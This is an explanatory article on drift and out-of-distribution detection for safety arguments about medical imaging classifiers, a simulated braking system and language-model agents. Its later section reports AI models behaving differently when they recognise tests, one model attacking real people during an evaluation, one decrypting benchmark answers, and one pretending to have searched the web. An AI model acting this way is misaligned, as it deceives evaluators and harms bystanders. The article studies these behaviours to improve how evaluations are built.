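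Some labels never arrive. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a clinic may order further tests only for patients the model flags. In the earlier example, where missed pneumonia cases rose from 10 to 55 per thousand patients, a clinic that checked only flagged patients would have seen the share with pneumonia rise slightly, from 50% to 53%. But if it had also tested a random sample of 100 unflagged patients, it would have found about seven missed cases, compared with one before.

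The clinic can check all flagged patients and a random tenth of the others, rather than everyone, and count each missed case in that tenth ten times. The resulting estimate is correct on average if every patient has a known chance of selection above zero. Prediction-powered monitoring also has to account for how the labelled inputs were selected, because it applies a correction measured on them to all the other inputs.

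Labelers also make mistakes, which matter most when the model's errors are rare. Suppose a model with two possible answers is wrong on 0.1% of images and an auditor is wrong on 1%, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 1.1% of images, mostly because of the auditor's mistakes. If the model's error rate doubles, the disagreement rate rises only to about 1.2%, and detecting that change takes about 72,000 labels, compared with 8,000 if the labels were error-free. Carefully rechecking every disagreement, or about one image in ninety, would remove the need for most of the extra labels.

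Rechecking disagreements between the auditor and the component does not catch mistakes they both make, such as overlooking a sign covered in snow. After a concept shift, these shared mistakes may become systematic. If the traffic code changes and auditors keep applying the old one, they will mark the component's outdated answers as correct, and the measured error rate will stay the same.

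## What have detectors caught and missed in medical imaging and driving?

COVID-19 provided a natural test of drift detection because it quickly changed the findings on chest X-rays. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia. A window test compared batches of 500 images from different months, using both an autoencoder's features and the classifier's outputs.

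The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance, since monitoring performance alone would not have revealed an obvious change in the patients. The result also means that a correct alarm about the inputs is weak evidence of lower accuracy in an assurance argument.

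The stable AUROC is not strong evidence that the classifier stayed as accurate, either. Software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, using a list of findings that predates COVID-19 and has no category for it. A classifier that reported "pneumonia" for a COVID-19 patient could therefore be scored as correct. Averages also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues altered the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings moved more.

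In the COVID-19 test, the reference batch moved forward in time along with the recent batch, so the alarm at the end of the first wave probably went off as the X-rays were becoming more like pre-pandemic ones.

### How large a change could the test detect?

Kore and colleagues also created changes by replacing part of a batch of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The test detected the change when 5% of the batch was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it detected the change only at 30%. This difference is smaller than it looks because the older group already made up 62% of all patients, so replacing 30% of the batch raised its share to 73%, a change of 11 percentage points. The younger group made up 6%, and replacing 5% raised its share to 10.7%, a change of about 5 points.

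An increase in the share of men was harder to detect. With 4,000 images per batch, the test detected it only when images of men replaced 40% of the batch, which would raise the share from 50% to 70% if half the patients were men originally. With 500 images per batch, the test missed even a 50% replacement. COVID-19 must have changed the images much more than this, since batches of 500 were enough to detect it. A clinic that takes 50 X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

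Input monitoring can still help a hospital that audits its model on labeled cases. Suppose it checks 90 men and 10 women each month, matching its patients, and the model is wrong on 8% of the men and 20% of the women. The audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix changes to 10% men and 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but an audit with the old quotas still gives 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a drift alarm can prompt a hospital to update its audit sample.

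### The same alarm for better and worse performance

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared alarms with performance in more detail. They used 130,486 retinal images from California and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale. Patients in the top three grades should see a specialist. The researchers simulated a shift by comparing images from only one group, such as women, with the full mix. Their best detector was a second classifier trained to separate old images from new ones.

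The table gives the model's performance on each group and how often that detector found the shift. The detector had at most 1,000 images for training and 500 for the test.

| Images during use | Correct grade | Referable cases caught | Other cases cleared | Shift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix, no shift | 87% | 66% | 98% | about 5% (false alarms) |
| Only the lowest accepted image quality | 84% | 66% | 97% | 100% |
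| Only patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 84% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Only White patients | 90% | 54% | 99% | 100% |
| Only women | 88% | 66% | 98% | 4% |

The detector found three of the four shifts every time, but the shifts affected patients differently. Among patients with other conditions, the model missed 18% of referable cases instead of 34%, even though its grading accuracy fell. Among White patients, it missed 46% even though its grading accuracy rose, so a manufacturer that tracked only grading accuracy would have considered this shift harmless.

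The missed shift to women did no harm by any of these measures. With 30,000 training images, the detector was more sensitive and found this shift 79% of the time, but the extra alarms would have been about a change that did not affect performance. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift need not lead to poor performance. They propose that an alarm should prompt the manufacturer to look for the cause and update its assessment of risks and benefits.

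*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the predictions, using two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier computes 1,024 features, which its last layer turns into a few outputs, so many changes to the features cancel out in that layer. The researchers made six such changes, which left every output the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the features raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor on the outputs never did.

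They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and compared batches of 200 images. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The researchers also tested which signals predicted harm. The average change in predicted probabilities was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities. The feature signals predicted this harm no better than always guessing the average seen in training. But a feature signal was the best predictor of a fall in AUROC, so the choice of monitor depends on which harm the safety claim covers. Neither classifier had reached the researchers' minimum AUROC of 0.75 even on unaltered images, and they make no claim about clinical safety.

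These results support the proposal in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) to test separately for data shift and for a fall in performance. Some hospitals can test for a fall in performance directly. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen et al., 2025) compared outlines that a model drew for radiotherapy with the outlines used in the clinic, and found 93 outliers, 16 shifts and one gradual drift in six months. This comparison does not assume anything about how unfamiliar images affect the model. But if clinicians start from the model's outline and correct it, they may leave some of its errors in place.

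### Training a detector on the change it later finds

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) simulated a clinic that received 100 images a day. In the first experiment, the clinic's model was meant for horizontal CT slices of the body, but some vertical slices arrived by mistake. Up to 1% of slices were vertical in the first month, and 3% to 5% were in the second. A CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations from day to day, raised an alarm two days after the increase.

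The detector behind this result was trained on slices labelled as right or wrong. In the journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, it caught 98.5% of wrong slices, while an autoencoder caught only 1.4%. The two-day delay therefore applies to a clinic that knows which mistake to expect and has labelled examples of it.

Even the trained detector rejected 11.6% of correct slices. On a day with four wrong slices out of 100, it would flag about 15, of which only four would actually be wrong. The CUSUM chart can still work because it compares the daily average score with its usual level, which already reflects how correct slices normally score.

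For chest X-rays, Zamzmi and colleagues assumed that nobody knew what the unfamiliar images would look like, and they trained the features only to separate healthy from abnormal X-rays. The detector caught 98.4% of images that were not chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 0.9% of those that were. It did worse on children's chest X-rays, which look more like the adult training images, catching 85.4% of them and wrongly flagging 14.9% of the adult images. When children's X-rays began to make up 3% to 5% of the simulated stream, the CUSUM chart responded quickly, but it had also raised false alarms before the change.

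The children's images came from a different collection, so the detector may have responded to another hospital's equipment as well as to age. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against concluding from the alarm that the patients' ages have changed. They did not measure how well a diagnostic model performed on the images, so the experiments cannot show whether the alarms would have been useful warnings of harm.

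Koch and colleagues also trained their best detector on unlabelled images from the changed group. A manufacturer could do this with recent images, though it would take more data and time. Labelled examples of a future fault are much harder to get.

### A detector that can stop a car from braking

The most complete driving example is SMIRK, which brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK works on simulated rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

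When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder tries to reconstruct that part of the image, and SMIRK does not brake if the reconstruction error is too large. This check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. A false alarm from the detector is therefore dangerous, because the car may fail to brake for a person.

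Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than sudden unwanted braking, but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing about unwanted braking. The component's safety requirements cover both hazards.

The unfamiliar objects in the tests were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The developers used cylinders to train the pedestrian network and to set the detector's threshold. They kept spheres and cones for internal tests, and cubes and pyramids for the final verification, which a separate team led. The shapes in the final test were therefore new to the detector, but the developers had tuned it on another simple shape.

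The developers made other design choices because of the shapes. The first version reconstructed the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not reject the shapes because they took up too little of the picture. The developers switched to reconstructing only the area around the detected object. They also turned the detector off within ten metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians. The final version therefore checks objects, and the published tests do not show that it would detect a change in weather or light.

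The table gives the results on the verification data. Each count is a number of images, so one pedestrian can appear in many of them.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector | Limit in the results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 | – |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
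| Correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% | at least 93% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 3% |

The detector removed 307 false detections, nearly all of them shapes, but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. The internal test had not revealed this problem. In that test, the detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and added only 20 misses.

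Adult men accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, and the only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker. No construction worker had appeared in the development data. Rejecting him was reasonable by the detector's standard, because he looked different from the people it had learned to reconstruct. But SMIRK's operational design domain explicitly includes road workers, so the car had to brake for him and the rejections were errors. Borg and colleagues' discussion of weak spots concentrates on partly hidden pedestrians and distant children.

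A separate rule could make such errors worse. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images show. One false alarm can therefore prevent braking for the rest of the car's approach.

Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which involved the construction worker. Two of the 25 still ended in collisions because the pedestrian started too close to the car. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with shapes. Repeated tests with small random changes to the speeds and distances were also successful.

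The safety case's conclusion that the component meets its requirements depends on the detector, because without it the rate of false detections is twice the limit. Even with the detector, two or more misses occur in 2.3% of five-frame sequences, which is within the 3% limit used in the results table but above the 1% limit in the written requirement.

Labelled tests can support this inference, which is about rejecting single objects. SMIRK does not require the detector to show that the road still resembles the test data, and the detector could not do so in its present form because it runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian. If the network overlooks people wearing a new kind of clothing, the detector never examines them and raises no alarm.

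### Detection in the driving safety lifecycle

Henriksson, one of SMIRK's developers, also worked with Ursing and colleagues on *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (2023), which proposes three uses for detectors before and after a car's release. Developers could make the frequency of unfamiliar inputs one of the criteria for release. They could also add unfamiliar images to the training data and use them to choose or extend the operational design domain. While driving, the car could respond to a series of unfamiliar inputs by moving to a safer state, for example by stopping.

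The release criterion treats a low alarm rate as a good sign, so it depends most on the detector's miss rate. In SMIRK, the construction worker was absent from the development data and caused most of the additional misses, but the detector rejected only about 4% of the images in which the network had found him. A team that looked only at the alarm rate might have concluded that the training data covered people like him well.

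Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), recommends measuring risk and coverage together. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the model's error rate on those inputs. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk. If risk does not fall, the detector is rejecting inputs without making the remaining predictions safer. This test is useful for single-input rejection because it connects the threshold to errors, but it needs labelled data that resemble the inputs the model will later receive.

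Henriksson also found that a detector's performance changes as the network is trained. An AUROC measured before a software update may therefore not apply to the updated network. The thesis includes tests on public driving images, which are more realistic than SMIRK's simulated ones, and recommends further tests in real-world scenarios.

### Natural and simulated changes

The studies differ in where their changes came from and in what the detector had learned about them beforehand.

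| Change | How it arose | Did developers tune the detector on it? | Effect on the monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in chest X-rays | Naturally | No | Average AUROC stable |
| New patient mix in chest X-rays | Researchers resampled real images | No | Average AUROC mostly stable |
| New groups or lower quality in retinal images | Researchers selected real images | Yes, without labels | Better or worse, depending on the measure |
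| Wrong CT slices | Researchers mixed in real images | Yes, with labels | Not measured |
| Children's chest X-rays | Researchers mixed in real images | No | Not measured |
| Blur, noise and similar faults | Researchers edited real images | No | Depended on the measure |
| Shapes on the road | Researchers used a simulator | On a similar shape | Fewer false detections, more misses |

In a simulation, researchers know when and how the data changed, so they can repeat the experiment and calculate detection and false alarm rates, as Koch and colleagues did. But they also choose the size of the change. A clinic is unlikely to switch suddenly from a full mix of patients to only White patients, and a smaller change would take more images to detect.

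COVID-19 is the only natural change in the table, and one event is too few to estimate a detection rate. It was also unusually large, and the classifier's measured AUROC stayed stable. None of these studies tested an input detector on a natural change known to have reduced the model's accuracy, which is the case that matters most for a safety claim. Koch and colleagues recommend testing detectors on the records of a medical AI system that went through real shifts. If those records include reliable diagnoses from before and after each shift, researchers could also check which shifts harmed the model and whether the detector would have raised an alarm in time.

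## Do the same detectors work for language models and agents?

The chest X-ray classifier in the COVID-19 study chose among 14 findings, and its developers knew which images they had used for training and testing. A general-purpose language model writes free text in reply to whatever a user types. The best argument for rejecting an input unfamiliar to a classifier is that the right label is not among its possible answers. That argument does not apply to a language model, which has no fixed set of classes. The model's training data also cover much of the public internet, and developers often do not disclose them.

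A language model still has a softmax score, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). But the score is less informative than it was for stop signs, because a low top probability for the first token of a reply may only mean that there are several good ways to begin.

Agents add a further difficulty. An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools, such as a browser or a command line. After the user's first message, most of what it receives is the result of its own actions. If x₁ is the user's message, a₁ the first action and x₂ its result, the probability of a whole run is

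P(run) = p(x₁) · π(a₁|x₁) · e(x₂|x₁,a₁) · π(a₂|x₁,a₁,x₂) · …,

where π describes the model and e the environment. A software update to the model changes π, so the later inputs change even if the users and the tools stay the same. Suppose 20 of every 100 inputs to a coding agent are logs from test runs, and a new version runs the tests twice as often. The share of logs rises to 40 out of 120, or 33%. A window test would detect this, although nothing outside the agent has changed. It might also detect a real fault, since an agent that has deleted the wrong file will soon receive unusual error messages, but by then the file is gone.

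### Which data should serve as the reference?

The stop-sign component's training images, test images and expected inputs were all from German streets, so it hardly mattered which of them a detector used as its reference. For a general-purpose model, the training data, test data and expected inputs differ widely, so the absence of alarms means something different depending on which one the detector uses.

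A company that builds on another company's model usually cannot sample the training data. The nearest substitute is the model's own probability for the text it receives:

u(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p̂(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the input. The exponential of this score is the perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A message in a rare dialect, or one with a pasted serial number, scores high. "How many of these tablets can I take?" scores low whether or not the model knows the answer. No alarm would mean only that the text resembles text the model has learned to predict. Nobody has tested the model's behaviour on most of its training data, so this kind of familiarity does not connect an input to any test result.

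Scores from the output layer are no easy substitute, since they did no better than chance in the sentence-pair experiment by Li and colleagues.

For a safety argument, the detector should compare live inputs with the evaluation set, because the test result was measured on that set. But developers of language models often choose test prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke a failure, so ordinary traffic differs from them. A detector that compared the two would raise an alarm continuously from the first day of use, like the loan monitor whose reference was data from 2008.

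Comparing new traffic with past traffic avoids the permanent alarm. A developer can turn each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and train a classifier to tell this month's conversations from last month's. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, use has probably stayed much the same. This helps if somebody measured the failure rate on last month's conversations. Otherwise the developer learns only that the model is probably failing as often as before, not how often that is. The classifier also cannot detect concept shift, since users may keep asking the same tax questions after the tax law has changed.

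Past traffic isn't a steady reference either. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) during deployment could explain part of this variation.

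### Can models tell a test from real use?

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how well a model can tell tests from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each one as real traffic or an evaluation, a method from a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues. Separately, monitors read the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written during the work, looking for statements that this was an alignment test and for any reasoning about how others were overseeing it. Scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues goals of its own, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score. The simulated conversations in the second row are tests built from real traffic.

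| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Stated suspicion of an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

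Across all the standard tests, including two private ones, the model recognised at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests. It mislabelled 5.4% of real-use transcripts as tests, so the total variation distance between tests and real use is at least 0.93 out of a possible 1. A detector that raised an alarm whenever at least one of three successive conversations looked real would have a false alarm rate of about 3% on test transcripts and would almost never miss a switch to real traffic.

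GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on simple cues such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A low rate of stated suspicion is weak evidence of realism. While solving the problems in the mathematics row, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it might be in an alignment test, but when asked, it recognised nearly all of them as test material.

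A high rate of suspicion in tests can also mislead, because it doesn't by itself show that tests differ from real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model has the same thought in 1% of real tasks, tests and use differ by at least 0.95 in total variation. If it has the thought in 96% of real tasks too, there is no difference between the two rates. Evaluators therefore have to compare the rate in tests with the rate in real use, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.2.

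Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

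### When behaviour depends on the cue

Recognising a test does no harm to the result if the model behaves the same way regardless. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property evaluation invariance. Let a be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Suppose that it fails at a rate f_test when it thinks it is in a test and f_real otherwise, and that nothing else differs. Then

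failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (a − b) · (f_real − f_test).

With a = 90%, b = 10%, f_test = 2% and f_real = 6%, the tests give a failure rate of 2.4%, but the rate in use is 5.6%. If real traffic stays stable all year, a detector that compares it with past traffic will correctly raise no alarm, even though the test result was wrong for real use from the beginning.

Both factors have to be large for this to matter, and developers publish more about the first than the second. As cheema notes, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In cheema's reading, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The 43% could include transcripts where the model refused a harmful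 request because it suspected a test and transcripts where it cheated for the same reason.

Experiments that change the cue can estimate the second factor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares runs of a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment belongs to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. The 34% is also not an estimate of the rate in real use, since the model might have suspected a test even without the line.

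Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. In long agent tasks, all six models responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective or an incorrect one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

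The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. peralice's line also gave the benchmark's purpose, which was to measure behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that more than to the word "benchmark". Either way, developers cannot assume that tests make the model look better than it is, or correct for the model recognising a test by adding a fixed margin.

A third kind of experiment changes the model's internal state. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had been behaving better because it believed it was being tested. Suppressing these features may also have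 had other effects on the model, which could explain some of the misbehaviour.

A model that recognises a test can sometimes bypass the task entirely. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Real research questions have no encrypted answer key, so a score obtained this way cannot transfer to real use.

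### Tests built from real traffic

Developers can narrow the gap between testing and deployment by drawing tests from real traffic. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in deployment. After release, they check the forecast by grading real traffic the same way.

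This also makes it easier to choose a reference. The evaluation set is now a sample of past traffic, so a window test that compares new traffic with it will not raise a constant alarm from the start. If the test later finds no difference, that is some evidence that the conditions under which the developers measured the failure rate still hold.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. In 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among categories of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a standard set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the 13.

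The forecasts for the size of each rate were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, down from eight before a correction that the researchers made after they knew the outcomes. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. It beat that assumption in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

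The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies both to its own later traffic and to the older conversations behind the forecast. Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the change in conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring about one release, but a safety argument that requires the actual rate to stay below twice the forecast could still fail.

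The method is also likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was within a factor of about 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data, a modest loss given that the WildChat conversations were at least two years old. A drift detector would almost certainly have flagged the old data, so here too we can infer little about the size of the error from a clear change in the inputs. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour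 most connected with agents, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, with at most two user messages in about two thirds of the sampled conversations.

Agents are hard to simulate even with private data. To continue an old coding session, the new model needs the files and network services as they were at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model, acting as judge, was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had access to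 the original session, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. A stronger judge might still find differences, and the sessions came from the subset for which the company had the complete code.

OpenAI also builds tests from incidents. After a model designed for long tasks had failures, the company paused its internal use and turned the failures into evaluations, reasoning that a test should match real sessions in length as well as content. It found that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. It also strengthened other safeguards in the same period, so the effect of the tests alone is hard to judge.

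OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. The other methods remain necessary because the simulation uses old traffic, which contains only what users could do at the time. If the developers connect the agent to a payment system next month, earlier sessions will contain no payments, so a simulation built from them cannot measure how often the agent pays the wrong person.

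## How much may an assurance argument claim when the detector is silent?

When a detector raises no alarm, engineers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much they have learned. They need the chance of a shift before the test, the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose they put the chance that conditions have shifted since validation at 10%, and their window test has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The test then raises no alarm in 30% of cases with a shift and in 95% of cases without one, so

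P(shift | no alarm) = 0.10 · 0.30 / (0.10 · 0.30 + 0.90 · 0.95) ≈ 3.4%.

The detector's silence is useful evidence because it cuts the chance of a shift from 10% to about 3%. But the result depends on the starting figure, which is usually a judgement. Engineers who start at 50% end at 24%. Silence from a weaker detector lowers the chance less, so with a miss rate of 65%, it falls only from 10% to 7.1%.

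A pure concept shift leaves the input distribution unchanged, so the detector raises an alarm only by chance and its miss rate is 95%. The absence of an alarm is then equally likely with and without a shift, so the probability of a shift stays at 10%.

Engineers usually have to consider both possibilities at once. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance of a change in the inputs, which the test misses 30% of the time, and a 5% chance of a pure concept shift. If the test raises no alarm, the chance of an input change falls to 1.6%, while the chance of a concept shift is 5.2%. The total has fallen from 10% to 6.8%, but about three quarters of what remains is concept shift, which further tests on the inputs cannot rule out.

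### Repeated tests and blind spots

A year without alarms is much stronger evidence than a day without one only if each test has a fresh chance of catching a shift that earlier tests missed. If that chance were 70% every time, ten tests in a row without an alarm would reduce the 10% to about one in a million. The assumption of independence is plausible if misses come from bad luck in small samples, but wrong if the detector cannot register the shift at all.

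Suppose instead that the detector always catches 68% of possible shifts and responds to the other 32% exactly as it does to unchanged conditions. Its average miss rate is still about 30%, and the first test without an alarm again lowers the chance of a shift to 3.4%. The second test leaves it at 3.4%, and so does the hundredth, because any shift the detector could catch would already have raised an alarm. If p is the starting chance of a shift and s is the share of shifts in the blind spot, the chance can never fall below

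p·s / (p·s + 1 − p),

however long the detector runs.

Adding more cars does not help if they all carry the same detector. SMIRK's detector, for example, runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it would not examine the people the network misses, even in a larger fleet. A check that misses different cases, such as a random sample of labelled images, can lower the figure further.

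Under Herd and Heinemann's confidence method, the calculated uncertainty can fall quickly as results accumulate. With no earlier evidence, the uncertainty remaining after n frames without a violation is 2/(n + 2), which is 0.17 after one window of ten frames and 0.002 after a hundred such windows. The method assumes that the windows are independent, but a hundred consecutive windows from the same stretch of road in the same light may contain little more information than one. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax this assumption in later work.

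### A bound on undetected failures

Kläs and colleagues include runtime detection in the calculation behind a safety target. For the stop-sign component in their example, they want to limit missed signs that come without a warning to the rest of the car. An input is out of scope if it falls outside the use for which the developers tested the component, for instance because the car has crossed into France or because Germany has redesigned its stop signs.

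Let q be the share of inputs that are out of scope, and f the failure rate on inputs in scope. Let d be the share of in-scope failures that the car detects at runtime, and e the share of out-of-scope inputs that it detects. An in-scope input leads to an undetected failure with probability f(1 − d), and these inputs make up 1 − q of the total. For the out-of-scope inputs there is no representative test, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that the component fails on every one of them. The failures that remain are those on inputs the car does not detect, a share of q(1 − e). Adding the two parts gives

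P(undetected failure) ≤ (1 − q) · f · (1 − d) + q · (1 − e).

(The published formula leaves out a term, q·f·d, which is less than one in a million in the example.)

The target is 0.002. The table shows how the highest acceptable value of f changes as the developers take more into account.

| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable failure rate in scope |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 |
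| Also out-of-scope inputs (q = 0.0005) | 0.0015 |
| Also detection of in-scope failures (d = 0.30) | 0.0021 |
| Also a GPS check (e = 0.495) | 0.0025 |
| Also wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.0015 |

The value of q would come from expert judgement, fleet records of where cars have driven, and the rate at which traffic signs have changed in the past. For d, the developers run their failure detector on about 200 missed signs from the test set. It catches 85, and a cautious lower bound on the detection rate is 0.30. For e, they assume that cars outside Germany account for half of the out-of-scope cases and that GPS catches 99% of these, which gives 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Solving the bound for f then gives

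f ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005 · 0.505) / (0.9995 · 0.70) ≈ 0.0025.

In this example, labelling mistakes affect the acceptable failure rate more than the GPS check does. The check raises the rate by 0.0004, while mislabelling one test image in a thousand lowers it by 0.001, because the developers have to assume that each wrong label hides a failure. With 100,000 test images and no runtime detection, the same rate of mislabelling cuts the number of misses the developers may observe from just under 149 to just under 64.

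A general novelty detector would add little here. Even if it caught every remaining out-of-scope input, the acceptable failure rate would rise only from 0.0025 to about 0.0029, because q is so small. The picture changes if one input in a hundred is out of scope. A component that never failed in scope would then still need

0.01 · (1 − e) ≤ 0.002,

so e would have to be at least 0.8. With an in-scope failure rate of 0.001 and d at 0.30, e would have to be at least 0.87. The GPS check alone would leave a failure probability of about 0.005, two and a half times the target. An argument of this kind therefore depends most heavily on e when the component often meets inputs its developers did not test.

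The worst-case assumption is pessimistic, since a component may well recognise a French stop sign. Developers can replace it with a measured failure rate for any kind of out-of-scope input they can collect and label, but not for inputs nobody has thought of.

### What is the detection rate for unknown novelty?

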